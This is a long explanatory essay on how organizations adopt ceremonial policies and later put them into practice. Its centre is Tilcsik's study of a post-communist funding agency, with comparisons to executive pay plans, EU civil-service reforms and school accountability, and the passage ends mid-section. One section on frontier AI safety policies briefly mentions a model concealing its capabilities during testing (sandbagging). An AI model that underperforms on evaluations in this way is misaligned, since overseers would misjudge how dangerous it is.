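# New hires and professional background as a route from paper policy to practice

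## What makes a policy ceremonial, and how can it become real?

Organizations often adopt formal policies that they do not follow, which sociologists call *decoupling*. A company may publish a policy, appoint an officer to look after it and describe it in the annual report, while the people who do the work carry on as before. A policy adopted mainly to look legitimate to outsiders is *ceremonial* (many authors write "symbolic"). Such a policy is occasionally put into practice later, and one explanation is that the organization has meanwhile hired people whose training taught them to believe in it. The clearest case comes from a state agency in post-communist Europe. Whether hiring can have this effect is now also a question for the companies that train the most capable AI models, which have published safety policies and hired safety specialists.

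### Rules as a source of legitimacy

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) gave the idea of ceremonial policy its standard form. It disputed the view that organizations have formal structures, meaning charts of departments and posts and the policies that connect them, because these are the most efficient way to coordinate complicated work. Researchers who had looked inside organizations kept finding rules that staff broke, decisions that nobody carried out and inspections too vague to control anything. If formal structure coordinates so little, its prevalence needs another explanation.

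Meyer and Rowan argue that people come to regard certain arrangements as the proper, rational way to run an organization. An organization with those arrangements gains trust, money and some legal protection, whether or not its work improves. They call these shared beliefs myths, meaning that people take them for granted without checking results; a myth in this sense could still be true. One of their examples is the No Smoking sign, which helps shield a company from a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces it. Another is the econometric analysis, which reassures investors even if no one reads or believes it. If the plan it supports fails, managers can cite it as proof that they were prudent.

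On this account, organizations don't simply follow the rules because general rules may not fit particular cases. A curriculum that the government mandates, for example, may not suit a given class. Rules from different sources also contradict each other, so a manager who inspected strictly would mostly produce a public record of the organization's own inconsistency. Managers therefore inspect little, state goals vaguely, avoid collecting figures on results and let staff settle practical matters among themselves. A hospital's stated goal, for instance, is to treat patients, which is easier to show than curing them. Managers also hand work to professionals and don't interfere with it.

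In Meyer and Rowan's account, professional staff help keep policy and practice apart, because a manager who has passed a matter to a qualified person no longer has to look into it. Hiring can also be ceremonial. Their example is a university that recruits a Nobel Prize winner and gains grants and reputation, but gets less teaching for its money. This founding text therefore contradicts, at least in part, the hope that specialist recruits will bring a paper policy to life. It offers an argument with illustrations and no data, so it can't settle the matter, but it does put the burden of proof on those who expect such hires to work.

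Meyer and Rowan think that people in decoupled organizations mostly act in good faith, and they decline to judge whether the arrangement is bad for society. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where a firm's units responded locally, without coordination from the center, the gap between policy and practice was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. Motive is therefore a poor test of whether a policy is ceremonial, and it is easier to check what people do under the policy.

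### An example: pay plans that paid nothing

The gap between policy and practice is unusually easy to see in American executive pay, because companies have to tell shareholders both that they have adopted a plan and what they have granted under it. A long-term incentive plan rewards a chief executive for meeting profit targets over several years. Investors liked such plans because they seemed to tie the executive's interests to those of shareholders, but executives had less reason to like them because the plans put part of their pay at risk.

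Westphal and Zajac (1994, *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*) followed 570 of the largest US corporations over two decades and found that a substantial number adopted a long-term incentive plan for their CEO but made little or no use of it. This was most common in firms with powerful CEOs and in firms that had been performing badly. Early adopters were more likely to want the incentive itself, while later ones may have adopted a plan because respectable companies had one by then.

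Westphal and Zajac's follow-up, *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (1998), identified 197 plans that companies in a sample of 408 adopted between 1985 and 1991. Companies made no grants under 102 of them. Share prices rose whether or not a company made grants. Over the two days around the announcement, they beat the expected return by about 1.9 percent for plans with grants and 2.1 percent for plans without, and further tests found no difference between the two effects. Companies that made no grants under their plans were also less likely in the next few years to split the jobs of chief executive and board chair, a reform that would have reduced the executive's power. So the paper policy had real effects, including reducing the pressure for a more serious reform.

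In the method section of their 1998 article, Westphal and Zajac report that they looked for grants in the years after companies adopted pay plans. Every company that ever made grants had done so at the start. Plans adopted near the end of the study period left little time for grants to begin later, and pay plans are a hard case because the person who stood to lose by one often had the most say over it. Still, the finding suggests that ceremonial policies don't take effect without some pressure.

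### Following a policy faithfully and missing its point

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, use the term policy-practice decoupling for the gap discussed so far, between what an organization writes down and what its people do. They also describe *means-ends decoupling*, in which an organization follows its policy faithfully but the policy does little for its intended goal. They argue that this second kind is now more common and more consequential, because outside pressure increasingly forces organizations to do what their documents require. Where it is hard to tell whether the required activity works, organizations add internal structure to monitor it, keep reforming themselves and often divert resources from their core goals. This judgment comes from a review of the literature, and nobody has compared how often the two kinds occur.

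*Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) describes, under a pseudonym, an international development charity that worked in Southeast Asia. Donors had begun to ask whether charities managed aid money rationally, so the head office in Britain introduced a single measure across the organization, the number of beneficiaries. Staff complied by repeating projects that raised the number, dropping the small experimental ones that had suited local conditions, and avoiding advocacy work, whose beneficiaries are hard to count. The number of toilets went up, but there was hardly any evidence that people's health improved. "In the books it's a success story. But for us it's a failure," the director for Asian operations told the researchers.

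This charity had almost no gap between policy and practice. The case would count as a clear success if the only question were whether staff followed the policy.

This is why means-ends decoupling matters so much when the newcomers are experts in procedure. Auditors, compliance officers and many risk managers know how to make an organization do what its documents require, so they may well be good at closing the first gap, but their training doesn't guarantee that the documents require anything useful. A capable compliance department can make everyone obey a badly chosen measure they used to ignore, which leaves the organization worse off than when they ignored it. Expertise in the subject offers some protection, but the charity's case shows its limits. The director in Asia knew perfectly well that toilets were not the same as health, but the head office had chosen the measure.

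Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, object to using "decoupling" for both the gap between policy and practice and the gap between means and ends. In their view, the first concerns how observers grant or withhold legitimacy, the second is a technical matter of tools that do not work, and the two ideas come from theories with incompatible assumptions. They add that people often discover their goals by finding out what they can do, so there may be no fixed end against which to judge the means. This seems fair as a point about theory, but it is still useful to consider both gaps when judging the effect of new hires, because the same recruit can reduce one while worsening the other.

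### What can make a paper policy bind

*Recoupling* means bringing practice into line with a policy that an organization adopted for show. The word is slightly misleading because it suggests that policy and practice once matched, and in many cases they never did. Some authors, including Ramoglou and colleagues, therefore write "coupling". Here "recoupling" applies whether or not policy and practice once matched.

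Several forces can bring it about, and they often work together:

- **Outside enforcement.** Courts, regulators and auditors can make a gap expensive. Ramoglou and colleagues describe a steep rise in auditing since the 1980s, especially in Britain and North America, which researchers connect with a general loss of trust in organizations.
- **A crisis.** An accident or a financial collapse can make the old practice impossible to defend.
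- **Exposure.** Critics reveal the gap, or merely suspect it, and managers respond with public promises. Haack and Schoeneborn describe how such promises can trap the firm morally, since outsiders can now take it to task for breaking them. On this view decoupling may be a passing phase on the way to real adoption.
- **Staff who believe in the policy.** People inside the organization carry it out because they think it is the right way to work.

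Staff who believe in a policy can help put it into practice, and some new hires arrive with that belief because of their *professional background*, meaning the training, earlier jobs and outside peers from which they take their standards of good work. Someone who learned elsewhere that a certain method is the competent way to do a job will tend to use it without being told to or inspected, and will feel embarrassed in front of former colleagues for not using it.

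Belief alone may not be enough, however. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at technology companies. These employees believed in their companies' stated principles and pushed for them resourcefully, but ethics practices were still significantly decoupled from changes in the products. The main reasons included the employees' lack of authority over products and their dependence on support from above. They made the most progress when they could present a concern as a matter of regulation or product quality. They mostly lacked a *decision post*, a position whose holder can make, approve or block the decisions that a policy is meant to govern.

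### What a frontier safety policy contains

A *frontier AI developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its *frontier safety policy* is its published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches them. Companies give these policies different names, such as "responsible scaling policy", "preparedness framework" and "frontier safety framework". Twelve companies had published one by 2025, following an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined all twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* for SaferAI, an organization that assesses how AI companies manage risk.

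The core of such a policy is a conditional promise. The company first picks the dangers it will watch for, typically help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and help with cyberattacks. For each danger it sets a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which a model would become seriously dangerous, and tests its models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must apply matching safeguards. These fall roughly into protection against theft of the model and protection against misuse by its users, such as input and output filters or monitoring. For example, a company might commit not to release a model that can give a novice substantial help in making a pathogen until the filters withstand a specified kind of attack. If the safeguards can't reach the required level, a strict policy commits the company to pause development or deployment. The policy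 also sets out who reads the test results, who can approve a release, who can stop one and who checks afterwards.

Any of these parts could be ceremonial. A company can set a threshold so high, or word it so loosely, that no model ever clearly crosses it. Staff can run tests whose results arrive after the launch date is fixed. A policy can list safeguards that the company only plans to develop, and it can name a decision-maker who never refuses. Stelling and colleagues found much policy text that leaves room for this. Thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. For the most serious steps, including pausing, most companies wrote that they "may consider" acting or would act "as appropriate". It was also unclear who had the final say or a veto.

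Stelling and colleagues scored the policies on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, with Anthropic highest at 34 and Cohere lowest at 8. The criteria are demanding, and the researchers grant that low scores may be natural in so young a field, so comparing the companies is more informative than looking at the absolute scores. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent overall. On governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, it would have scored 75 percent, against a median of 20. Only Anthropic described anything like a dedicated executive risk officer in detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

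These scores rate only the documents, and a company may be more or less careful than its policy suggests. Meyer and Rowan's work suggests that a ceremonial policy would have vague goals and light inspection, but a cautious lawyer would write much the same policy in a field where nobody yet knows the right thresholds. Telling a ceremonial policy from a cautious one therefore requires seeing the decisions the company makes.

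Means-ends decoupling is also possible here and probably harder to detect. A developer could run every test on its list, on time, and learn little because the tests measure the wrong thing or the model conceals what it can do during testing (called sandbagging). Most of the twelve policies had almost no process for finding dangers outside the categories already listed. For the risk that people lose control of a model, companies mostly described open research questions where they should have described safeguards.

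Unlike most regulation, these policies are largely written by the companies they govern. A developer chooses its own thresholds, runs or commissions the tests, interprets the results and can revise the document. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that had weakened earlier commitments without clear justification. Governments have begun to give these policies legal force. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer can show compliance by signing a code of practice that requires it to submit a policy meeting specified criteria. A California law, SB-53, requires large developers to publish a policy and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although what would count as a violation remains unclear. Meyer and Rowan wrote in 1977 that powerful organizations, such as car manufacturers, try to get their own procedures written into society's rules. A law that penalizes a company for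 breaking its own commitments gives it a reason to word them vaguely, which leaves most of the real decisions to the employees who apply them.

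## How did new staff put a paper formula into practice in a post-communist state agency?

András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (*Academy of Management Journal*, 2010) describes the clearest case of new staff turning a ceremonial policy into a real one. A government agency in a post-communist country, with about 120 staff, distributed public money to about 70 subsidiary organizations. In 1995 the agency adopted a formula for dividing the money. Its senior officials worked around it for the next ten years, and from 2005 the agency used it in full.

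Most research on decoupling compares many organizations from the outside and records which of them follow their policies. Tilcsik wanted to know how decoupling develops over time, so he studied one agency. He conducted 25 interviews, which covered 17 of the 19 officers involved in the funding decisions, and read internal and public documents. He disguised the agency's identity.

### What the formula could and could not control

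Under formula funding, an agency sets its criteria in advance and uses them to calculate each recipient's share. If officials instead judge each case, they can take account of circumstances, but they can also favor whoever bargains best.

Suppose an agency has $100,000 to divide between two subsidiaries, using a formula based on the number of people each serves. A serves 600 people and B serves 400, so A should get $60,000 and B $40,000. The officials think this is wrong because B has an old building and serves a poor district, and they would rather give each $50,000.

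Officials can't give each subsidiary $50,000 if they have to distribute all $100,000 by the formula. But suppose they distribute only $60,000 by the formula and keep $40,000 to allocate at their discretion. The formula gives A $36,000 and B $24,000. The officials then add $14,000 for A and $26,000 for B, bringing each to $50,000. They have applied the formula correctly to most of the money, but it has not affected the result.

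Officials who keep back a fraction *d* of the budget can cut any recipient's money to (1 − *d*) times its formula share, but no further. By Tilcsik's figures, the agency gave out nearly 40 percent of its funds outside the formula in the years of decoupling. Even if the rest followed the formula, officials could cut a subsidiary's money by almost two fifths of its formula share. After the change, the agency gave out less than 3 percent outside the formula. In the invented example, holding back 3 percent would let officials raise B from $40,000 to at most $41,800.

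### From 1995 to 2005

The agency adopted the formula because outsiders pressed it to. The officials who ran the agency, whom Tilcsik calls the Old Guard, did not believe in the formula. They thought subsidiaries differed in ways no formula could capture, and they kept making many of the decisions themselves.

Although officials worked around the formula, the agency still needed people to collect the data, run the calculations and write documents that would satisfy the outsiders. It hired young economists and statisticians to do this. At this point the case fits Meyer and Rowan's theory well, because the work of these qualified staff helped the agency to look as if it followed its policy.

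The recruits, however, thought the formula was the right way to distribute public money. They wrote memos arguing that the agency should use it, and their superiors ignored them for years. The recruits knew the formula better than anyone else at the agency, but their expertise and persistence do not seem to have been enough at this stage, because other people made the decisions.

In 1997, two years after the agency adopted the policy, the Old Guard held the decision-making posts and the young specialists prepared documents for them. By 2007 the specialists and people who shared their views were in control, though the formal policy was the same in both years. Control shifted because Old Guard members left at the mandatory retirement age, the agency promoted some of the newcomers, and the newcomers had two allies in senior positions.

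Only 19 officers were involved, so a few retirements and two sympathetic senior colleagues could shift the balance. The same shift would take much longer in a ministry with thousands of staff.

### The model and its conditions

Tilcsik concludes that, under certain conditions, decoupling "may carry seeds of its own decay". An organization that adopts a policy for show can set off changes in its staff that later make the pretense unsustainable. The process has five steps, and the agency's story suggests what each depends on.

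1. **Powerful insiders adopt a policy that they do not believe in.** Outsiders demand it, and the insiders have enough control over daily decisions to avoid following it. The process also needs the outsiders to keep asking. If they had lost interest in 1996, the agency could have dropped the formula and the paperwork together.
2. **Keeping up the appearance creates specialist work.** A formula needs data and calculation every year. A statement of values needs a page on a website, and a policy of that kind would probably never have brought a statistician into the agency.
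3. **The organization hires people who can do the work, and they turn out to believe in the policy.** Skill and conviction came together here because the recruits had learned formulas as good practice. An organization that could train its existing staff, or find specialists with no opinion on the matter, would get the paperwork without the belief.
4. **The newcomers stay, keep their views and rise.** The agency's specialists did so through years of being ignored. Others in their place might have resigned, or come round to the way their seniors saw things.
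5. **They use their new authority to put the policy into practice.** This depends on posts becoming vacant, on the specialists being eligible for them, and on the posts carrying real power over the decisions in question. A promotion to head of reporting would not have moved any money.

The Old Guard seem to have made their mistake at the third step, when they treated the recruitment of a few junior economists as a clerical matter. None of these recruits could decide anything when they arrived, so the people who hired them had little reason to ask what they believed.

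### Belief or self-interest?

Before Tilcsik, the usual explanation of decoupling was that powerful people avoid carrying out policies that go against their interests. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Explaining institutional decoupling*, studied large American corporations that announced programs to buy back their shares, which investors welcomed as a check on how managers spent money. Some companies carried out the programs and others largely did not. Decoupling was more likely where top executives had power over their boards, and where executives had learned that they could get away with it, either from their own experience or through directors who sat on the boards of other companies that had done it.

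The agency fits this account up to a point. Officials who decide how much each subsidiary gets control something the subsidiaries want, and a formula takes that control away. The newcomers also had a stake, because people who understood the calculation mattered more once it determined the funding. Since each side's convictions suited its position, interviews are a weak guide to motives here. Few people say that they opposed a reform because it would have made them less important.

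Tilcsik argues that the ideology of powerful members matters as well as their power. The best evidence is that the newcomers, after they won, cut the share of money handed out at officials' discretion from nearly 40 percent to under 3 percent, which limited their own discretion as much as anyone else's. They now held the Old Guard's posts and could have kept this discretion to favor subsidiaries they liked. A theory of pure self-interest would predict at least some of that.

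The years of memos also support this conclusion, but more weakly. Annoying superiors year after year would probably hurt a junior official's career. However, the recruits could work out when their superiors would have to retire, and one who was willing to wait might have thought that being known for the formula would eventually help their career.

The newcomers may have given up discretion partly to avoid the trouble that came with it. Every subsidiary that might get an extra grant has a reason to ask for one, and a formula lets an official refuse without a quarrel. *Formula Funding of Public Services* (Smith, 2003), an economic analysis of such schemes, describes this as one of the political uses of formulas, which act as arbiters in complex bargaining situations. But the Old Guard had faced the same trouble and chosen to put up with it, and the most natural explanation is that the two groups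 had different ideas of good administration.

### Without mandatory retirement

The claim that decoupling undermined itself is only half true of the agency. The decision to decouple explains why the specialists were there, but their superiors left because of a retirement rule that applied to officials whatever they thought about formulas. The rule would have removed them on the same dates if the agency had never adopted a formula.

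If the Old Guard had been free to stay, the formula would probably have remained half-used for longer. Memos had not persuaded them, and nothing suggests that another five years of memos would have. Outside pressure had produced documents but had not changed where the money went. The two senior allies might have achieved something alone, but they were two people among 19.

The rule changed only when people retired, but the timing mattered because the newcomers also had to stay. An ambitious economist who sees no prospect of promotion can leave for a bank or a ministry, and the agency then has to hire another junior person to do the paperwork and start again. Enough of these recruits were evidently willing to wait ten years, but whether they would have waited 20 is unknown.

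This is also a reason to be careful with studies that find no late implementation. An observer who had stopped watching the Old Guard's agency after a few years would have concluded that its formula would never be put into practice. Westphal and Zajac's 1998 study of executive pay plans found no late implementation, but it left the latest plans little time to come into use.

### Would the formula have won anyway?

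The most serious rival explanation is that market ideas and Western methods of public management were spreading through the whole region. On this view, the agency would have ended up using its formula no matter whom it hired in the 1990s, because by 2005 nearly any educated person of working age would have found formulas normal.

In *Reforming Education Finance in Transition Countries*, a World Bank book on six countries in Europe and Central Asia, Alonso and Sánchez (2011) write that paying schools a fixed amount per student had been widely introduced. Formulas were also common in richer countries. Smith (2007) conservatively estimates that the UK distributed £150 billion of public spending a year by formula.

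Two facts about the agency count against the strong version of this explanation. The Old Guard lived through the same decade and read the memos too, but they did not change their practice. And the change came when new people took over the decision posts, whereas a general drift of opinion would more likely have reduced ad hoc payments gradually. Neither fact is decisive, because opinion could shift entirely between generations, with older people keeping their views and younger ones arriving with new ones, and this would look just like what happened.

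The two explanations overlap, since university economics courses were one way market ideas reached the agency. They differ over what hiring specialists added. If market ideas were everywhere, ordinary recruitment would have brought in staff inclined to use the formula, and hiring economists to do the paperwork at most sped up the change. If they were not, the ideas entered the agency through the paperwork jobs. Deciding between the explanations would require a similar agency that adopted a similar formula without hiring specialists, and Tilcsik had no such agency to compare.

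### What one agency can prove

A single case can show that something is possible and how it came about, but not how often it happens. Researchers are also more likely to write about an agency where a paper policy was put into practice than about one where the statisticians gave up, so the literature may make the outcome look more common than it is. Crilly and colleagues' study of multinational corporations also suggests caution. Managers tended to fake compliance deliberately when stakeholders knew much less than the managers did, and to muddle through when stakeholders wanted incompatible things. The agency's decoupling looks deliberate. Where decoupling comes from confusion, there may be no Old Guard to outlast, and replacing the senior staff might achieve little.

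Tilcsik disguised the agency, so other researchers can't return to it or check his reading against the public record. He presumably had to do this to get officials to talk about evading a policy.

Officials were recalling decisions and motives from years before, after the outcome was known. They could easily have wrongly remembered believing in a policy that is now in force, or remembered their former opponents as more stubborn than they were. It helps that the interviews covered 17 of the 19 officers, so the account does not rest on a few victorious reformers. Budgets and staff lists can also confirm how much money bypassed the formula and who held which post. They provide much less evidence of why the Old Guard resisted, which is central to the argument about belief.

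### Who lost by the change

The Old Guard of communist-era officials held that a formula ignores real differences between subsidiaries. Their objection was reasonable, not just obstruction of modern experts, and economists who favor formulas acknowledge a version of the same problem. Smith argues that formulas can increase efficiency and equity, but warns that they can also create perverse incentives and encourage recipients to avoid risk, particularly among smaller units such as schools and general medical practices.

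Small units suffer most because some costs stay the same however few people a unit serves. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a formula pays $100 per person served and that any building costs $20,000 a year to keep open. A subsidiary that serves 1,000 people gets $100,000 and spends a fifth of it on the building. One that serves 150 people gets $15,000 and can't pay for the building at all. A well-designed formula can add a fixed sum for each site, but only if somebody foresees the need for it, and other problems will arise that nobody foresaw. Officials with discretion can deal with such cases as they arise, but the agency's officials could do this for only a few, because less than 3 percent of the money was left for ad hoc payments.

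There is also a strong case against discretion. *Per Student Financing in ECA School Systems*, a World Bank paper on schools in Eastern Europe and Central Asia, describes how governments based budgets on previous years while the number of children fell and families moved. The region ended up with too many schools and very few students per teacher. In Armenia, 47 percent of schools had fewer than 300 students by 2003. Officials who consider every institution's special circumstances will find it hard to close any of them, and keeping a half-empty one open takes money from other uses.

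The Old Guard lost control over the money and saw the agency abandon their idea of good administration. Subsidiaries that had done better under case-by-case decisions than under the formula presumably lost too. Some of these had only been good at bargaining, while others may have had needs that the formula missed. The two groups would have looked much the same from the outside.

Tilcsik set out to explain how the agency came to use the formula, not whether the subsidiaries served the public better afterwards. The agency's practice came to match its policy. But if the formula measured the wrong things, the young economists who brought the two into line also created a gap between the agency's practice and the public's needs. The Old Guard might have noticed this, but they had retired.

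## Have newcomers had the same effect in other organizations?

Tilcsik's agency began using the formula after people who believed in it had taken over the decision-making posts. Studies of other organizations mostly cover one part of that sequence. Some examine whether a job changes what people believe, and others examine what happens when someone new takes charge. The closest comparisons come from the same region and roughly the same years.

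### What officials in post-communist ministries believed

Eight post-communist countries in Central and Eastern Europe joined the European Union in 2004. Before admitting them, the EU wanted evidence of a professional civil service, in which ministries choose and promote officials for ability rather than party loyalty. Their governments passed civil service laws, but critics suspected that many existed only on paper.

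Meyer-Sahling, Lowe and van Stolk, in *Silent professionalization* (2016), asked whether dealing with the EU at work had changed what officials thought. They surveyed ministry staff in seven of the eight countries in 2008 and received 2,586 responses. They measured support for a merit-based civil service on a scale built from four questions, which covered advertising jobs openly, recruiting the best candidates, promoting people on performance and keeping political connections out of promotion.

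Officials who worked on EU matters scored 0.16 standard deviations higher than those who did not, after allowing for country, ministry, age, education and experience. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread.) When the researchers instead matched each official with a similar one who differed only in whether they did EU work, the gap was 0.20. Average scores in Hungary, the highest of the seven countries, and Slovakia, the lowest, were 0.90 apart. The gap associated with EU work was small but probably real, at about a fifth of the gap between those two countries.

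The kind of contact with the EU mattered. Among the 1,375 officials whose work the EU affected, those for whom applying EU rules was more important were somewhat more favorable to merit (0.08 for each standard deviation of importance). Meeting officials from Brussels and other member states made no difference, which does not fit well with the idea that people pick up professional standards from outside peers. Meyer-Sahling and colleagues suggest that officials receive rules as instructions, whereas those who attend EU meetings negotiate over the rules and learn how differently other countries run their ministries.

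EU law has almost no rules on how a country should manage its civil servants, so the researchers had to explain how working with it could change an official's view of promotion. Their example is public procurement. EU directives require ministries to award contracts openly and treat bidders equally, and an official who applies these principles every day may conclude that a ministry should fill its jobs the same way. This is plausible, but the survey did not test it.

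Studying abroad had no detectable link with attitudes, but officials who had done so were about nine percentage points more likely to work on EU matters. Each additional working language added about eleven points. This suggests that background influenced who got the job, and the job may then have influenced opinions. Tilcsik's economists, by contrast, were already convinced when they arrived. The comparison is loose because the survey did not record where or what people had studied abroad, and because university courses teach formula funding more directly than how a ministry should promote its staff.

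Officials with one to five years' service were more favorable to merit than those in their first year, while those with six years or more were not. Perhaps newcomers learn quickly and later forget. Meyer-Sahling and colleagues have a more interesting guess: most of the longer-serving officials joined before the new civil service laws, so they weren't taught to value merit early in their careers, when they would have been more receptive.

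These findings come from a single survey at one date. Officials who already favored merit may have sought out EU work, and only repeated surveys of the same people could rule that out. Personnel managers passed the survey link to an unknown number of staff, and between 10 and 30 percent of staff in the chosen ministries replied. Just over half of the respondents said that EU matters affected their work, but *A case of partial convergence* (Meyer-Sahling and Van Stolk, 2015) found that only a small proportion of civil servants in the region worked on them full-time. Even if EU work does increase support for merit, most officials would therefore have had little exposure to it.

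### Everyone believed in merit, and promotion still went to the connected

The same survey asked officials how promotion worked in their own ministries. *Sustainability of Civil Service Reforms in Central and Eastern Europe* (Meyer-Sahling, 2009) reports the answers by country. The percentages below are of officials who agreed or strongly agreed.

| Country | Promotion should depend strictly on performance | Good performance leads to promotion in my ministry | Political connections can speed up promotion in my ministry |
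|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 84 | 62 | 37 |
| Estonia | 95 | 50 | 11 |
| Latvia | 94 | 46 | 38 |
| Slovenia | 89 | 46 | 53 |
| Poland | 95 | 35 | 60 |
| Hungary | 95 | 32 | 72 |
| Slovakia | 83 | 24 | 59 |
| Average | 91 | 42 | 47 |

Across these seven countries, what officials believed about promotion on merit was almost unrelated to what their ministries did. Hungarian officials were as committed to it as any in the region, but they were also the most likely to report that connections helped. Lithuanian officials were among the least committed in principle, yet they were the most likely to find that good work was rewarded.

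The simplest explanation for the gap between 91 and 42 percent is that the people who believed in merit mostly did not decide promotions. In Hungary, Poland and Slovakia, ministers or prime ministers chose the top officials below them, with few or no constraints. Some respondents surely gave the answer they thought proper, and some officials who were passed over may have blamed politics unfairly, but these biases are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

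This is a problem for any account in which an organization changes once enough of its staff hold the right views, because nearly all the staff held them. Tilcsik's recruits had the same difficulty during the years when they were writing memos, and they overcame it by getting the posts.

### Did turnover also undo reforms?

Meyer-Sahling followed civil service reforms in eight Central and Eastern European states for the first years after they joined the EU, using a survey, legal analyses by country experts and more than 200 interviews. Only Lithuania, Latvia and, to a lesser extent, Estonia continued their reforms. Hungary and Slovenia improved in some respects and slipped in others. In Poland, Slovakia and the Czech Republic, governments abolished civil service institutions without replacing them.

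New governments brought in their own people. Until 2006 the Polish Civil Service Office ran competitions for directors of ministry departments. A reform that year let ministers choose directors freely as political appointees, and the appointments of deputy directors and heads of unit often became political too. In Slovakia a change of government in 2006 led to a major turnover of staff, sometimes as far down as heads of unit. Each of the three countries had also received advice from older member states through an EU exchange scheme called twinning, mainly given to their civil service offices. When governments abolished those offices after joining the EU, much of the expertise was lost.

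Warsaw and Bratislava differed from Tilcsik's agency in who picked the replacements. At Tilcsik's agency, a retirement rule removed the Old Guard regardless of their opinions, and some of the people who moved up had already worked there for years. In Warsaw and Bratislava, the people replacing staff had political reasons for doing so, and the reform's supporters were among those who could lose their posts. Turnover brings in the convictions of whoever makes the appointments, so it can end a reform as effectively as it can start one.

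In 2001, Hungary set up a senior executive service that gave top officials better pay and more job security. The reform was meant to protect experts, but the governing parties used it to install their own affiliates, and the government abolished it in 2007.

Meyer-Sahling (2011), in *The Durability of EU Civil Service Policy in Central and Eastern Europe*, attributes the differences between the eight countries almost entirely to domestic politics, especially to how governments alternated. The Baltic states also changed prime ministers, but without wholesale swings from one side of politics to the other. The article classes Slovenia as a reversal and Hungary as a reorientation, so the classification of the countries in between clearly depends on judgment. In both accounts, the Baltic states continued their reforms, and Poland, Slovakia and the Czech Republic reversed theirs.

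Five years is also a short time, since Tilcsik's formula took ten. Poland had already begun to rebuild its civil service by the 2009 report. Meyer-Sahling expected the push to come partly from graduates of the National School of Public Administration and from the corps of nominated civil servants, who had outlasted the office that championed them. If these groups did rebuild it, Poland would look much more like Tilcsik's agency than it did in 2008.

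### Empty shells and outright repeal

Dimitrova (2010), in *The new member states of the EU in the aftermath of enlargement*, asks why some of the rules that countries adopted for the EU took hold while others did not. She distinguishes three outcomes: a government can reverse the rule, the rule can take hold so that informal habits come to match it, or it can become an "empty shell" that stays on the books while people follow unwritten rules instead. The last outcome is the same as decoupling.

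In her account, the outcome depends on whether the people who can block a decision oppose the rule, and on the consequences of repealing it. These people are politicians and senior officials and, in weak post-communist states, business networks with informal access to them. The EU can punish a country that repeals a rule belonging to EU law, so opponents of such a rule will tend to keep it but ignore it. Civil service independence was a condition of membership but not part of EU law, so a government that disliked it could drop it once the country had joined. An earlier version of the argument, Dimitrova's *Institutionalization of Imported Rules in the European Union's New Member States* (2007), adds that rules deciding who gets money are likely to suffer "capture", meaning that interested parties take them over.

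Dimitrova offers these as hypotheses with a few illustrations, including the parallel formal and informal rules that she and a colleague were finding in Bulgaria's handling of cultural heritage. Her framework leaves little room for officials who come to think a rule is right. She sets that explanation aside because there was too little evidence of rules spreading in this way and because it is hard to say in advance what one would observe. The agency Tilcsik studied provides some of that evidence, but it fits neither explanation neatly, since the believers mattered only after they had become the people who could block decisions.

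Her test for whether a rule has taken hold is less convincing. Because daily practice is hard to observe on a large scale, she proposes counting supporting rules, such as secondary legislation, action plans and manuals. Tilcsik's agency had so much paperwork that it would have passed that test for years while its officials worked around the formula.

The framework implies that an empty shell, a rule kept only on paper, may be more useful to later reformers than a repeal, and this deserves more attention than Dimitrova gives it. The agency had to keep its formula on paper, so it went on employing people who understood it. Poland and Slovakia were free to abolish their civil service offices, which also removed the posts where supporters of the rules might have stayed until they could apply them.

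### A principal who could act at once

A newcomer who starts at the top can change practice without waiting. Tim Hallett spent two years observing an urban elementary school in the United States for *The Myth Incarnate* (2010). The school was officially committed to accountability, the idea that schools should be held to common standards, but teachers ran their lessons largely as they saw fit. Then a new principal arrived who meant to enforce accountability. She began to supervise teachers closely, and practice moved toward the policy.

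The teachers described the result as "turmoil". They had lost their settled understanding of what the job was and how others would judge it, and many turned against the principal. Hallett's title refers to Meyer and Rowan's idea of a myth, and the episode is close to what one would expect from their account of loose inspection once an administrator begins to inspect.

The principal could do quickly what the agency's economists could not do for years because she held a decision-making post from her first day. But she also had to work through the people she had overruled. By the time the economists were in charge, most of their opponents had retired, and dividing a budget by formula needs the cooperation of very few people. Teaching happens out of sight in thirty classrooms, and a newcomer at the top can order inspections but still depends on the old staff to do the work.

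One school isn't enough to tell how much of the trouble came from accountability and how much from this principal's way of imposing it. *Teachers' Work in Trying Times* (Rooney, 2015) helps somewhat, because it describes similar problems at two other urban elementary schools, one with good test results and one with poor ones. Rooney observed and interviewed 17 teachers over two school years. In her account, mandatory routines tied teaching to accountability policy. Teachers had to follow a set pace through the curriculum, write measurable objectives and start lessons with a prescribed short exercise. The pressure was heavier in one school than in the other, but teachers in both reported less room for professional judgment, less satisfaction in the work and poorer relationships with students and each other.

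So routines can also close the gap between policy and practice, and they can leave staff worse off even when no single difficult principal is to blame. Neither study shows whether the children learned more. Accountability policy treats teachers as the main influence on students' results, but Rooney argues that these routines made it harder to keep them in the job, so the policy may have been driving away the teachers it relied on.

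### Therapists at a rape crisis center

Newcomers can also change an organization without changing its practices. For *Institutionalization as an Interplay Between Actions, Meanings, and Actors* (2002), Tammar Zilber studied a rape crisis center in Israel through participant observation, interviews and documents. The center was founded by feminist activists who saw rape as a political matter, a product of the relations between men and women. Over the years, more of the people who joined were therapists, who saw the center chiefly as a place to help individuals recover from trauma.

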